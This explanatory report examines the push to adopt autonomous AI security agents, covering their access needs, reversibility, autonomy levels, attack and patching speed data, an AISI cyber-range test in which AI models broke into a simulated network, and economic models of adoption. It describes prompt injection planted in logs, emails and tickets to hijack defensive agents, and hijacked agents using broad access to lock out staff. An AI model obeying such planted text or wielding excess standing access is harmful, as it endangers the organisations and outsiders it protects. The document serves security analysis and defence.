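# Pressure to adopt autonomous AI defenders and the risks of granting them access

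## What autonomous AI defenders do and what access they need

An autonomous AI defender is an AI agent that takes security actions, such as patching a program or cutting a machine off from the network, without a person approving each one. Most of the newer ones run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM agent as a system in which the model plans, calls software tools, acts on an outside environment and adapts to the results. An agent with the right permissions can disable a stolen account itself instead of just describing how to do it, as a chatbot would.

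Such agents add to security tools and services that organizations already use. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records activity, flags attacks and can isolate the machine. Its alerts go to a security operations center, a team of analysts who separate real attacks from false alarms. Many organizations have no such team, or none at night, and hire an outside firm to watch their systems around the clock and act on attacks, a service called managed detection and response (MDR). Organizations therefore already give software and outside firms the power to interfere with working computers, but giving that power to a language model is new.

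The decision also affects outsiders. A security externality is a harm or benefit to others from one organization's security choices, for which that organization neither pays nor is paid. A hospital that patches promptly denies attackers a base for reaching its suppliers, but it isn't paid for this protection. A software supplier's agent can go wrong and harm customers who had no say in how the supplier configured it.

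### One flaw, from disclosure to cleanup

Suppose a researcher discloses a flaw in an open-source library that a retailer uses in its online shop. Attackers can read the same notice as the retailer, and they can compare the library's old and new code to find the flaw. Google reported that an AI framework did this kind of comparison with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

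The retailer must learn of the flaw before it can act. SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an agent from Harness, which sells software-delivery tools, that watches for new disclosures. The company's goal is for the agent to supply a validated fix within minutes.

Then comes triage, because most organizations have more known flaws than time to fix them. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells federal agencies in its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to rank flaws on four factors:

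- how exposed the affected machine is;
- whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used;
- whether attackers can automate the exploit;
- how much an attacker can do after a successful break-in.

Agents can do much of this sorting. Microsoft's Vulnerability Remediation Agent, which is in limited preview, ranks the flaws on a company's Windows devices by severity score, exposure and number of machines affected. It then writes step-by-step instructions for an administrator.

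While the retailer waits for a proper fix, it can temporarily block exploits of the flaw. Shirudo, an open-source tool from OpenAI and Cisco, does this on Linux with small AI-generated programs that leave the service running, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026).

Writing the fix requires the shop's source code. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* on its Codex Security product, the system copies the code into an isolated container that exists only for that job, maps the places where an attacker could get in, and searches past and new code changes for likely flaws. It tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in the container, keeps the logs as evidence, and proposes a small patch. Reproducing a flaw confirms that the danger is real but does not show that the checkout page will still work after the patch. OpenAI tells customers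 that the product does not replace manual review.

Deployment is the step that requires write access, meaning permission to change a system rather than only read it. The makers do not let their tools take this step alone. Codex Security writes patches, but a person inspects each one and submits it as a pull request, a formal proposal to change the code. Harness's remediation agent creates the pull request itself, but a developer has to approve it. Microsoft's agent gives instructions to an administrator, who does the work.

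Installing a patch does not remove an intruder who got in earlier, so CISA's directive requires agencies, in designated cases, to check whether an adversary compromised the machine before it was patched. AI agents that search logs and investigate alerts can do much of this checking. If they find an intruder, the next task is containment.

### What each job requires

The blast radius of an account, agent or supplier is everything that can be damaged if it fails or an attacker takes control of it. The blast radius varies a good deal from job to job.

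| Job | Access required | Can anyone reverse the action? | Worst result of an error or a hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Read access to logs, network traffic and endpoint records across the organization | There is no change to undo, but nobody can recall leaked data | The agent misses an intrusion, or hands an attacker sensitive records and a map of the network |
| Investigating alerts | Read access to security data, sometimes including the text of emails; permission to change an alert's status | Yes, if someone notices: an analyst can reopen the alert | The agent closes the alert for a real attack and nobody looks at it again |
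| Containing an intrusion | Power to cut off devices, block addresses and disable accounts | Usually, though the lost working time does not come back | The agent locks out the whole workforce, administrators included |
| Writing patches | Read access to source code, an isolated place to test, permission to propose changes | Yes: a reviewer can reject the patch, or withdraw it later | A faulty or malicious change passes review and ships to every user of the software |
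| Deploying patches | Write access, usually at administrator level, to every machine that needs the patch | Partly: rolling back works only on machines that still start and respond | Many machines fail at once, or all of them run an attacker's code |

Attackers are most likely to hijack an AI agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in data the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. This works because an LLM receives its instructions and the data it reads as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) lists log entries, email bodies and ticket notes as places where an attacker can plant such text. Defensive agents are especially exposed because much of their work is reading what attackers have written. For example, the phishing agent that Microsoft sells needs permission to read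 the content of emails that employees have reported as suspicious.

Containment shows how important the column about reversal can be. Microsoft's security suite, Defender, has a function called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from devices, email and accounts into a single incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then blocks or disables them without asking staff first. As safeguards, security staff can undo every action, isolation of a device expires after a set time, and customers can exempt particular accounts or machines, though Microsoft advises against exemptions. Microsoft reports a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions. By this it means precision, so at most about one action in a hundred should affect a machine or account the attacker doesn't control.

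That figure comes from ordinary production data. It does not cover missed attacks, and it is weak evidence about an adversary who deliberately triggers the mechanism. A SANS Institute paper warns that in certain conditions an attacker could use the new automatic isolation feature to disable all user accounts, as CSO Online (2026) reported. Being able to reverse the action helps less when the people who would reverse it have lost their accounts. To disable an account, Microsoft by default uses the domain controller's LocalSystem account, which is the most powerful built-in account on the server that manages everyone's logins.

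### Advising, asking and acting alone

Some agents, such as Microsoft's Vulnerability Remediation Agent and, in practice, Codex Security, only produce findings and instructions for people to act on. Others, such as Harness's remediation agent, prepare an action and carry it out once a person approves. A third group acts alone, and people learn of the action afterwards from a log or a notice. Microsoft's attack disruption works this way, but it is atypical because it relies on a mixture of purpose-built models and chooses from a fixed set of responses, whereas an LLM agent might improvise. Microsoft introduced it in 2023, so unattended containment is older than most of the agents now on sale.

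Shahriar and colleagues use a finer scale with four levels: systems that only make recommendations, copilots that assist an operator, agents that need approval at critical points, and systems that work end to end with little or no human involvement. The levels describe a system's authority rather than its model's ability, so the same model can serve as a copilot in one product and act alone in another. In the 274 papers they surveyed, defensive agents had less autonomy than offensive ones because they often needed human approval. Companies may have deployed systems with more or less autonomy than those described in published research.

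One product can also sit at two levels. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts by itself whenever a relevant alert appears. It closes the alert if it judges it a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the threat real. This is cautious for most purposes, but when the agent closes an alert on its own, it also takes the case out of the analysts' queue. The agent records its reasoning for every verdict, so a supervisor who samples the closed cases can catch mistakes.

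Customers increasingly choose how much autonomy an agent has. In CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR*, a workspace for building automated responses, each workflow has its own setting, from human approval to fully autonomous execution. The workspace connects to a company's identity, cloud and network tools and logs every agent action. Changing a workflow's setting could therefore let an agent act without approval through the same connections.

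### Autonomy and access are separate choices

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes an agent's agency from its autonomy in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. Agency is the range of systems an agent may reach and the operations it may perform there. Autonomy is how far it can decide and act without a human. AWS notes that an agent may have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. Yet the matrix's four categories raise the two together, from none of either to full agency and autonomy, so a reader who skips the definitions could easily conclude that an agent with more of one must have more of the other.

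Microsoft's products show that an agent with more autonomy can have less access. The alert triage agent reaches its verdicts alone, but for cloud and identity alerts it needs only read access to security data and permission to manage alerts. It cannot disable an account or change a server. The Vulnerability Remediation Agent has less autonomy, since an administrator must start each run and make any recommended changes themselves. Read-only roles are enough for it, but by default it runs with the identity and permissions of the administrator who set it up, which may be far broader. When someone renews the agent's login, it switches to that person's credentials.

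The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that an account should hold only the permissions its task needs. Microsoft recommends it for the triage agent, and *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* recommends it for Security Copilot agents more generally. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, says a compromised agent should expose no more than a compromised user would. Pilots tend to grant more access than the task needs. Patel describes trial accounts that receive broad roles "just for testing" and still hold them six months later.

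Access varies in duration as well as breadth. Standing access is permission held all the time rather than only for a particular task. Security teams have spent years trying to reduce it for human administrators, using tools such as Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, which grants powerful roles for a limited period. Privileged Identity Management does not support long-running background work, so customers cannot use it when they run the alert triage agent under an ordinary user account. Microsoft suggests giving the account a distant expiry date instead, which leaves the agent with narrow but standing access. The company's preferred option is a dedicated agent identity. AWS lists just-in-time privilege elevation, in which an agent receives extra powers only when a task requires them, among the controls for highly autonomous agents.

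### Three claims

Commercial arguments for autonomous defense tend to move quickly from how fast attackers act to what powers the defender should have. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* page compares the fastest breakout time in 2025, 27 seconds, with manual investigations that take minutes or longer, and offers AI that acts at machine speed. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. Microsoft similarly argues that human teams cannot keep pace with ransomware that can encrypt an entire environment in under an hour. Both companies sell the defenses they recommend, and their reasoning combines claims that need separate proof.

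One claim is that attacks have become faster. The relevant field measurements are breakout times, the time to exploit (how long a flaw is known before its first use in an attack), and the time organizations take to patch. A record time, such as 27 seconds, is weak evidence of how fast a typical intrusion is.

Another claim is that speed requires autonomy. This holds only if attackers get ahead because defenders wait for a person, and if cheaper measures, such as a temporary shield or a human night shift with authority to act, can't prevent that. Economic models can show when adoption pays and whom it harms. Government deadlines and insurance terms show whether governments or insurers are pushing organizations to adopt. The history of managed security shows what people with delegated authority have achieved, and controlled tests show how well agents patch and respond in practice.

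The last claim is that autonomy requires broad standing access. Microsoft's triage agent is evidence that sorting alerts doesn't require broad access, though its trouble with time-limited roles is weak evidence that the access must be standing. Containment and deployment are harder cases, because a defender that can reach only a few machines cannot stop an intruder on the others. The evidence on those tasks comes from attempts to manipulate agents and their human supervisors, from incident reports, and from designs that grant an agent narrow powers for a short time.

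## Measurements of attack speed, patching speed and delegated authority

Some security firms and government bodies measure breakout time, which starts when an intruder gets into a network, while others measure time to exploit, which starts when a flaw becomes public. The results range from seconds to weeks. Breakout time matters mostly for containment, and time to exploit matters mostly for patching. A defender that must isolate machines within minutes may still have days to install a patch.

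### Breakout time

CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes for 2025. The figure covers eCrime, the company's term for intrusions by criminals seeking money, and excludes government hackers. CrowdStrike says this was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout it recorded took 27 seconds, and in a separate intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes of the break-in.

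CrowdStrike does not explain in its announcement how it computes the average. Breakout times can run to days, so a few slow intruders would raise a mean well above the typical time. If 29 minutes is a mean, more than half of the intruders probably moved faster than that.

The trend in average breakout time is harder to interpret than its level. The average covers only intruders who got past the first machine, because those stopped there have no breakout time. If defenders got better at stopping slow intruders there during 2025, the average would fall even without attackers speeding up.

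A person who is on shift, trusts the alert and has authority to cut off the machine can do so within 29 minutes, but not within 27 seconds. The case for autonomous containment therefore depends on how many intrusions come close to the 27-second record. The share of intruders who break out within five minutes, for example, would be more informative than either published number.

In its *Digital Defense Report* for July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft found that AI had cut from days to minutes the time attackers need to find passwords, spread through a network and steal data, according to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026). The company added that none of the methods were new. The report's opening statement makes the same days-to-minutes claim about the whole "security cycle" (Microsoft, 2026), a term too vague to measure.

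In a summary of the report for security chiefs, Microsoft (2026) says that the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions. The first documented case of fully automated ransomware extortion, which the security firm Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, dates from July 2026. CrowdStrike's average had fallen to 29 minutes before then, so fully autonomous attackers are unlikely to have caused the drop. Human attackers' use of AI tools, ordinary scripts and stolen passwords may have contributed.

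### Time to exploit

Microsoft gives several figures for how soon attackers use a new flaw, and they measure different things. The median time from discovery of a flaw "in the wild" to weaponization is under 24 hours, but weaponization means only that a working exploit exists, whether or not anyone has used it. The time from public disclosure to exploitation, which is closest to the usual meaning of time to exploit, has shrunk to single-digit days. Microsoft also reports a median of 5.3 hours between the start of a new container, a packaged program running in the cloud, and the first attempt to exploit it. This last figure reflects how constantly attackers scan the internet, and it would be short even if every flaw they tried were years old.

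Microsoft also points out that CISA added more than 110 flaws to the KEV catalog between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. That speed applies only to a small, dangerous minority of flaws. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 newly published flaws in the first half of 2026. The periods differ slightly, but the catalog's additions come to well under 1% of the total. CISA doesn't learn of every attack, so the true share of flaws that attackers exploit is higher. Still, an organization that could reliably pick out the flaws attackers will use would have far fewer urgent patches to install.

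Fast patching can't protect organizations that are attacked before a patch exists. They have to rely on detection, containment and limits on what each account can reach. CrowdStrike reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. This is presumably 42% of the vulnerabilities CrowdStrike saw used in attacks, since attackers use so few of those published. It is also a share of vulnerabilities, not of victims. Attackers often keep using a vulnerability after its disclosure, sometimes against many more targets, and a quick patch protects those later targets.

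### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured what an AI attacker can do without human help. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

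*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy range and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. In April, AISI reported that the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had solved a much easier range in 3 of 10 attempts. That range was a small, weakly defended network, and its builders had deliberately left a way in, which Zero Energy did not have.

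*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows domains for corporate work, management and research, with defenses such as endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started with a network connection but no company login. Its only instruction was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

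Several conditions favored the attacker:

- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated endpoint protection, but no analysts and no human or AI incident response.
- A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. They included Credential Guard, which makes login secrets harder to steal.
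- The machines had only patches from before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.
- The models ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards against cyber misuse.

Other conditions made the task harder, as the models had no internet access, no real employees to trick and few of the forgotten old machines found on real networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget could improve them. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold inside it, which would show how much the router error helped.

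GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These times cover a whole attack, so they aren't comparable with breakout times. A team watching the network would have had hours to notice most of the attempts, though it is unknown whether it would have done so. The test is therefore better evidence that skilled attacks are becoming cheap than that they are too fast for people to respond to.

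Shahriar and colleagues cite a study on a live network of about 8,000 machines in which a team of AI agents called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human professionals. ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. Cheaper attacks can overwhelm a security team by their number, even if each one is slow enough for an analyst to stop.

### How fast organizations patch

The telecom company Verizon publishes the best-known figures on patching in its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of these breaches, which made flaws the most common entry point for the first time, but even perfect patching would not have prevented the other 69%.

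Verizon also looked at how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with flaws in the KEV catalog. CyberScoop reports that the organizations fully remediated 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43.

The 26% and the 43-day median probably measure different things. If organizations left about three quarters of the flaws at least partly open, the median time to close a flaw everywhere could not be as short as 43 days. Verizon describes the median as the time for a vulnerability to be "fully patched by detection", which suggests that it is based on individual detections, such as one flaw on one machine. An organization has fully remediated a flaw only when it has fixed every affected machine. If so, a typical machine gets its patch in about six weeks, but some neglected machines stay unpatched.

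Some of Verizon's data came from companies that sell patching tools. Abbasi (2026), a Qualys employee, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymized remediation records over four annual editions. Tenable (2026) also contributed data, and recommends automated remediation on the page where it presents the findings. The companies' commercial interest doesn't mean the figures are exaggerated. Organizations that pay for a vulnerability scanner probably patch better than those that don't, so the average organization may be slower than those in Verizon's sample.

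AI attackers are a poor explanation for the decline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to research flaws. A more likely cause is the growing number of flaws to patch. The median organization had 11 KEV flaws to patch in the earlier year, and Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the increase at roughly 50%. Fixing 38% of 11 flaws means fixing about four, as does fixing 26% of 16 or 17. The calculation is rough, because it multiplies a median by an overall share, but it suggests that organizations fixed about as many flaws as before while the list grew. *Security Stagflation* likewise describes the problem as one of quantity, with remediation productivity flat.

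An organization is exposed to a flaw for roughly the time it takes to patch it minus the time attackers take to exploit it. Attackers take under ten days and patching takes about 43, so attackers could add less than ten days to the exposure however fast they become, while faster patching could cut it by over 30. This calculation overstates the danger to any one organization, since the first attack using a flaw usually hits someone else.

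People can still approve patches at that pace. An agent could write, test and schedule each patch, and a person would have days to check it, even under a three-day deadline like the one US agencies now face for certain flaws. Human approval slows patching when there are too many patches to check. Grouping low-risk patches or ranking them better would reduce the reviewers' workload without letting the agent deploy anything by itself.

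Microsoft (2026) recommends that security teams stop reporting the number of patches they deploy and instead report how quickly they mitigate a danger. This would give credit for temporary protections as well as patches.

### How much authority AI defenders have

Figures on the adoption of AI agents don't measure how much authority the agents have. Microsoft reports that 88% of enterprises are experimenting with agents and that 82% of leaders plan broader rollouts within 12 to 18 months. These numbers cover agents for every purpose, and an experiment may be a single pilot in which the agent can't change anything. A survey of autonomous defense would need to cover which actions an agent may take without approval, and on how many machines.

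Shahriar and colleagues provide more detail about research systems. They placed 47 offensive and 35 defensive ones on their four-level scale:

| Level of autonomy | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: only recommends | 0 | 5 |
| 1: copilot that assists an operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2: acts, but needs approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3: works end to end with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

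They conclude that all the offensive systems can execute actions, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones. These figures count every system above level 0, including copilots, so they make the two groups look more alike than they are. At level 3, the shares are 83% for offensive systems and 14% for defensive ones. The defensive systems that take actions mostly handle alerts or follow predefined repair procedures. One of the few that reach level 3 works on threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, which doesn't require control over anyone's machines.

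Twenty-seven of the defensive papers cover detection, and only six cover responding to an attack. Shahriar and colleagues explain that quarantining a machine or cutting its connection can seriously disrupt an organization's work. They regard the restrictions as a deliberate choice, not a sign that the models are less capable. Offensive prototypes often run in sandboxes, isolated test environments where a mistake does no harm, so their developers have little reason to require approval. The survey also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who studied working security operations centers and found that language models mostly assist analysts and seldom make decisions alone.

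Microsoft urges customers to invest in AI defenses that match attackers' speed, but its own findings are a reason for caution about how much access those defenses get. Coker reports that the company attributes most of the success of its red team, the staff who attack systems to test them, to "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". Microsoft also warns that an attacker who compromises an agent inherits the agent's access to other services. An AI defender with broad permanent permissions would add to the weakness that the red team exploits.

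### Stronger models for vetted defenders

OpenAI gives approved security users versions of its models that refuse fewer cyber requests. According to Thesis9, it offers such a version of GPT-6.2 through a trusted-access program called Daybreak and still monitors what these users do. The public version has tighter safeguards.

OpenAI restricts access because it rates both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk framework. A model reaches this tier if, without human intervention, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. AISI believes its Zero Energy result supports the rating.

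Such a program could give defenders a head start. A company could have a model attack a copy of its network for the price of a Zero Energy run, then close the routes the model found. The head start may be short, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months at orchestrating attacks. If that lag holds, they would match GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-2027. AISI cautions that past gaps do not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

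Membership in a program such as Daybreak does not show that an organization has given an AI agent authority to act, because a vetted researcher can use the model on a copy of software with no access to the machines that run it.

### Whether faster attacks explain adoption

Attackers' speed plausibly pushes organizations to adopt autonomous defense for containment, where minutes can matter. But organizations might also adopt these tools because they can't hire enough analysts, an agent costs less than a night shift, or their supplier promotes the feature. These explanations can all be partly true, and they predict different patterns of adoption.

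| Explanation | Where adoption should be highest | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attacks | Containment, including at organizations with a full night shift | Dates when customers turned off human approval, compared with earlier breakout times in their industry |
| Staff shortages | Organizations with unfilled posts or no night cover, for sorting alerts as much as for containment | Vacancies and shift rosters from before adoption |
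| Cost | Organizations where an agent saves the most money | Prices of AI services, wages and security budgets over time |
| Vendor promotion | Customers whose supplier bundles the feature or turns it on by default | Use of the feature before and after a supplier changes the default |

A shortage of staff explains the available evidence at least as well as the speed of attacks does. In Verizon's data, organizations fell behind on patching as their lists of urgent flaws grew, before AI-assisted attacks became common. Research on defensive agents concentrates on detection, which involves a lot of reading, and has largely avoided the rapid response that fast attackers would seem to demand. However, research topics are only a rough guide to what companies buy, and a staff shortage can itself slow the response. An organization with nobody on duty overnight might need an autonomous defender even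 against an intruder who takes four hours to move beyond the first compromised machine.

The timing also suggests that AI attackers did not create the original demand for autonomous defense. Microsoft's attack disruption feature predates the first documented fully automated extortion attack by three years, and human ransomware gangs were already fast enough to make it useful. AI may now be strengthening that demand, and a company that adopted the feature in 2023 and expanded its use in 2026 could have had a different reason each time.

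Many of the speed figures come from firms that also sell defenses, so vendor promotion is difficult to rule out. Ignoring their data would be a mistake, because these firms see far more attacks and machines than most outsiders do. The greater risk is selective reporting, since a company can publish its fastest case and leave out the distribution. Microsoft's admission that AI-orchestrated attacks are still few is more credible because it does not help sell AI defenses.

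Records of individual incidents would give the most direct test of whether defenders need autonomous systems to respond fast enough. For each intrusion, the records would need to show when the first reliable alert appeared, how long it took a person to act on it, and what the attacker did in the meantime. If most of the damage happened during that delay, even at organizations with staff on duty and authorized to act, the case for autonomous containment would be strong. If most of it happened before any alert appeared, the organization would need better detection, and removing the approval step would achieve little.

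## Economic models of the decision to adopt

A firm gains from an autonomous defender if the attacks it stops would have cost more than the agent's own mistakes and hijackings do. The same decision can be a net loss for society once harm to outsiders is counted. Economists have modeled such decisions since the early 2000s, usually for baggage screening, antivirus software or patches. Much of that work applies to AI defenders, though some of its assumptions don't hold for them.

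### One firm's calculation

Suppose a firm has a 50% chance each year of a serious attack through a newly disclosed flaw. (All the numbers here are invented.) When people must approve every fix, attackers break in before the flaw is fixed in 30% of such attacks. With an autonomous defender, the share falls to 10%. A break-in costs the firm $10 million, so the defender saves it an average of 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) × $10 million, or $1 million a year.

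The agent also brings risks. Say there is a 5% chance each year that it causes an outage costing $4 million, and a 1% chance that attackers hijack it and do $30 million of damage to the firm. Together these cost an average of $0.2 million + $0.3 million = $0.5 million a year. The firm comes out $0.5 million ahead before paying for the product, so it adopts.

Now suppose a hijacking would also do $70 million of damage to other firms. This adds 0.01 × $70 million, or $0.7 million, to the expected annual cost, so adoption becomes a net loss of $0.2 million a year for all the firms combined. The firm still adopts, because it doesn't pay the $0.7 million.

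Outsiders can also gain from adoption. The defender in this example prevents an average of one break-in every ten years. If each of those break-ins would have spread and cost other firms more than $2 million, adoption is worthwhile for society as a whole after all.

Whether adoption is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of a hijacking. Adoption breaks even for the firm when that chance is about 2.7% a year, and for everyone together when it is 0.8%, not counting any break-ins that would have spread. Few firms could distinguish between these rates from experience, since a firm with a 3% yearly risk has an 86% chance of going five years without a hijacking.

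Better attackers also raise both the benefit and the expected cost of adopting a defender. If a serious attack became certain every year, the defender's benefit would double to $2 million. But if the same attackers raised the chance of a hijacking from 1% to 6%, the expected cost to the firm would also reach $2 million, leaving no net gain.

So far, autonomy has been compared only with the firm's existing slow approvals. A fairer test would also include the alternatives. In the table below, narrow access makes the agent less effective but cuts the damage from a hijacking by four fifths. The firm pays an extra $0.3 million a year for on-call staff who can approve a fix within minutes.

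| Option | Attacks that succeed | Savings | Cost to the firm | Cost to others | Net for the firm | Net for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent, broad access | 10% | $1.00m | $0.50m | $0.70m | +$0.50m | −$0.20m |
| Autonomous agent, narrow access | 18% | $0.60m | $0.26m | $0.14m | +$0.34m | +$0.20m |
| On-call staff | 15% | $0.75m | $0.30m | $0 | +$0.45m | +$0.45m |

The firm picks broad access, which is the worst of the three options for the firm and everyone else combined. Slightly different numbers would change its choice, since the option of using on-call staff comes within $50,000 of using the agent. But the example shows that a security externality can distort how much access a firm grants, as well as whether it adopts an agent at all.

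### When a partner's defenses matter

The firm in this example controls its own risk, but real intruders often arrive through a supplier or a partner. Economists use the term interdependent security for cases where an organization's risk depends on others' protection as well as its own. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta in transferred luggage.

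The simplest version has two identical firms, each of which decides whether to pay a cost c for protection. An unprotected firm suffers a loss L from a direct attack with probability p. An unprotected partner passes an attack on with probability q. Protection stops every direct attack but does nothing about attacks that arrive through the partner, and being hit twice costs no more than being hit once. The expected cost to a firm is then:

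| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is protected | c | c + qL |
| Firm is unprotected | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

If the partner is protected, a firm saves money by protecting itself when c is below pL. If the partner is unprotected, it saves money when c + qL is less than pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. This limit is lower because the firm's own protection doesn't prevent the loss if an attack reaches it through the partner.

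If L = $10 million, p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and c = $1.9 million, the two limits are $2.0 million and $1.8 million. The cost lies between them, so each firm wants protection only if its partner has it. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. In one, both firms protect themselves, and in the other, neither does. Each firm's cost is $1.9 million in the first and $2.8 million in the second.

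It might seem that stronger attackers would push both firms into buying protection. That depends on what the attackers get better at:

| | Limit if the partner is protected | Limit if the partner is unprotected | Outcome when protection costs $1.9m |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, q = 0.1 | $2.0m | $1.8m | Both or neither |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.1 | $3.0m | $2.7m | Both |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.4 | $3.0m | $1.8m | Both or neither |

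When direct attacks become more frequent, protection is worth buying for a firm whether or not its partner buys it. But if AI also makes it easier for attacks to spread from one firm to the next, it again becomes possible that neither firm protects itself. Stronger offense therefore doesn't necessarily increase adoption. CrowdStrike's breakout times are little help in estimating q because they don't cover movement between organizations.

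For computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no larger than p, which rules out the last row of the table. Larger networks produce the same result even under this assumption. For a firm in a network of n firms where all the others are unprotected, the limit is p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L. At p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, it is $1.97 million for five firms and $1.77 million for six, so adding the sixth firm restores the outcome in which nobody buys protection. As the network grows, the limit falls toward zero. The limit for airlines levels off instead, because a bomb explodes only once, while malware can copy itself to every machine it reaches.

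One firm's commitment to buy protection can sometimes lead all the others to buy it too. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, work out the smallest group of firms whose protection would have this effect, and show that this group is also the cheapest. In the six-firm example, the group is a single firm. Once it buys protection, each of the others has only four unprotected partners, and the most that protection is worth to it rises to $1.97 million, above the $1.9 million price. A large customer could start this by buying protection itself, or a trade association could require its members to buy it and refuse to deal with firms that don't.

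Other remedies change the firms' financial incentives. In the two-firm example, a fine of just over $0.1 million for going without protection would leave only the outcome in which both firms buy it, so neither would pay the fine. Full liability for damage passed to others would make each firm buy protection at any cost below (p + q)L, or $3 million. But courts would have to establish where an attack came from, and investigators in the Lockerbie case needed months of forensic work to trace one bag. Kunreuther and Heal also discuss insurance, which works best in their model when a single insurer covers every firm.

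Fines and liability matter most when protection is somewhat more expensive. At $2.4 million, neither firm in the example would buy protection even if the other did, although both would be better off if they both bought it. A promise by one firm to buy first achieves nothing, because the other has no reason to follow.

Kunreuther and Heal assume that protection has no side effects, which is a poor fit for an AI defender. Suppose attackers can hijack a partner's defender and use it to reach the firm, with probability r. The most the firm would pay for its own defender when its partner has one is then p(1 − r)L instead of pL. If r is larger than q, the probability of an attack through an undefended partner, then a defended partner is more dangerous than an undefended one, and each firm has more reason to adopt when the other doesn't. With p = 0.3, q = 0.1, r = 0.4 and the same $1.9 million cost,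 exactly one of the two firms adopts. Whether adoption spreads from firm to firm therefore depends on how safe each firm's defender is for its partners.

Firms may also be able to block attacks that come through their partners. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) models firms that can pay separately to secure their own operations and each connection to a partner, or share the cost of removing risks at their source, which may be cheaper than guarding every connection. Cooperation across the whole network is attractive when firms know only their own costs, but it can break down when they can observe each other's costs and efforts, because some then leave the others to pay. A firm worried about its suppliers might get more protection from tighter control of what each supplier can reach than from a faster defender of its own.

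### When protection moves the attack elsewhere

Kunreuther and Heal assume that attack probabilities stay fixed whatever defenses firms adopt. But a ransomware gang that finds one firm well defended may attack another instead. One firm's defenses then raise the risk to others, and firms can end up with too much protection.

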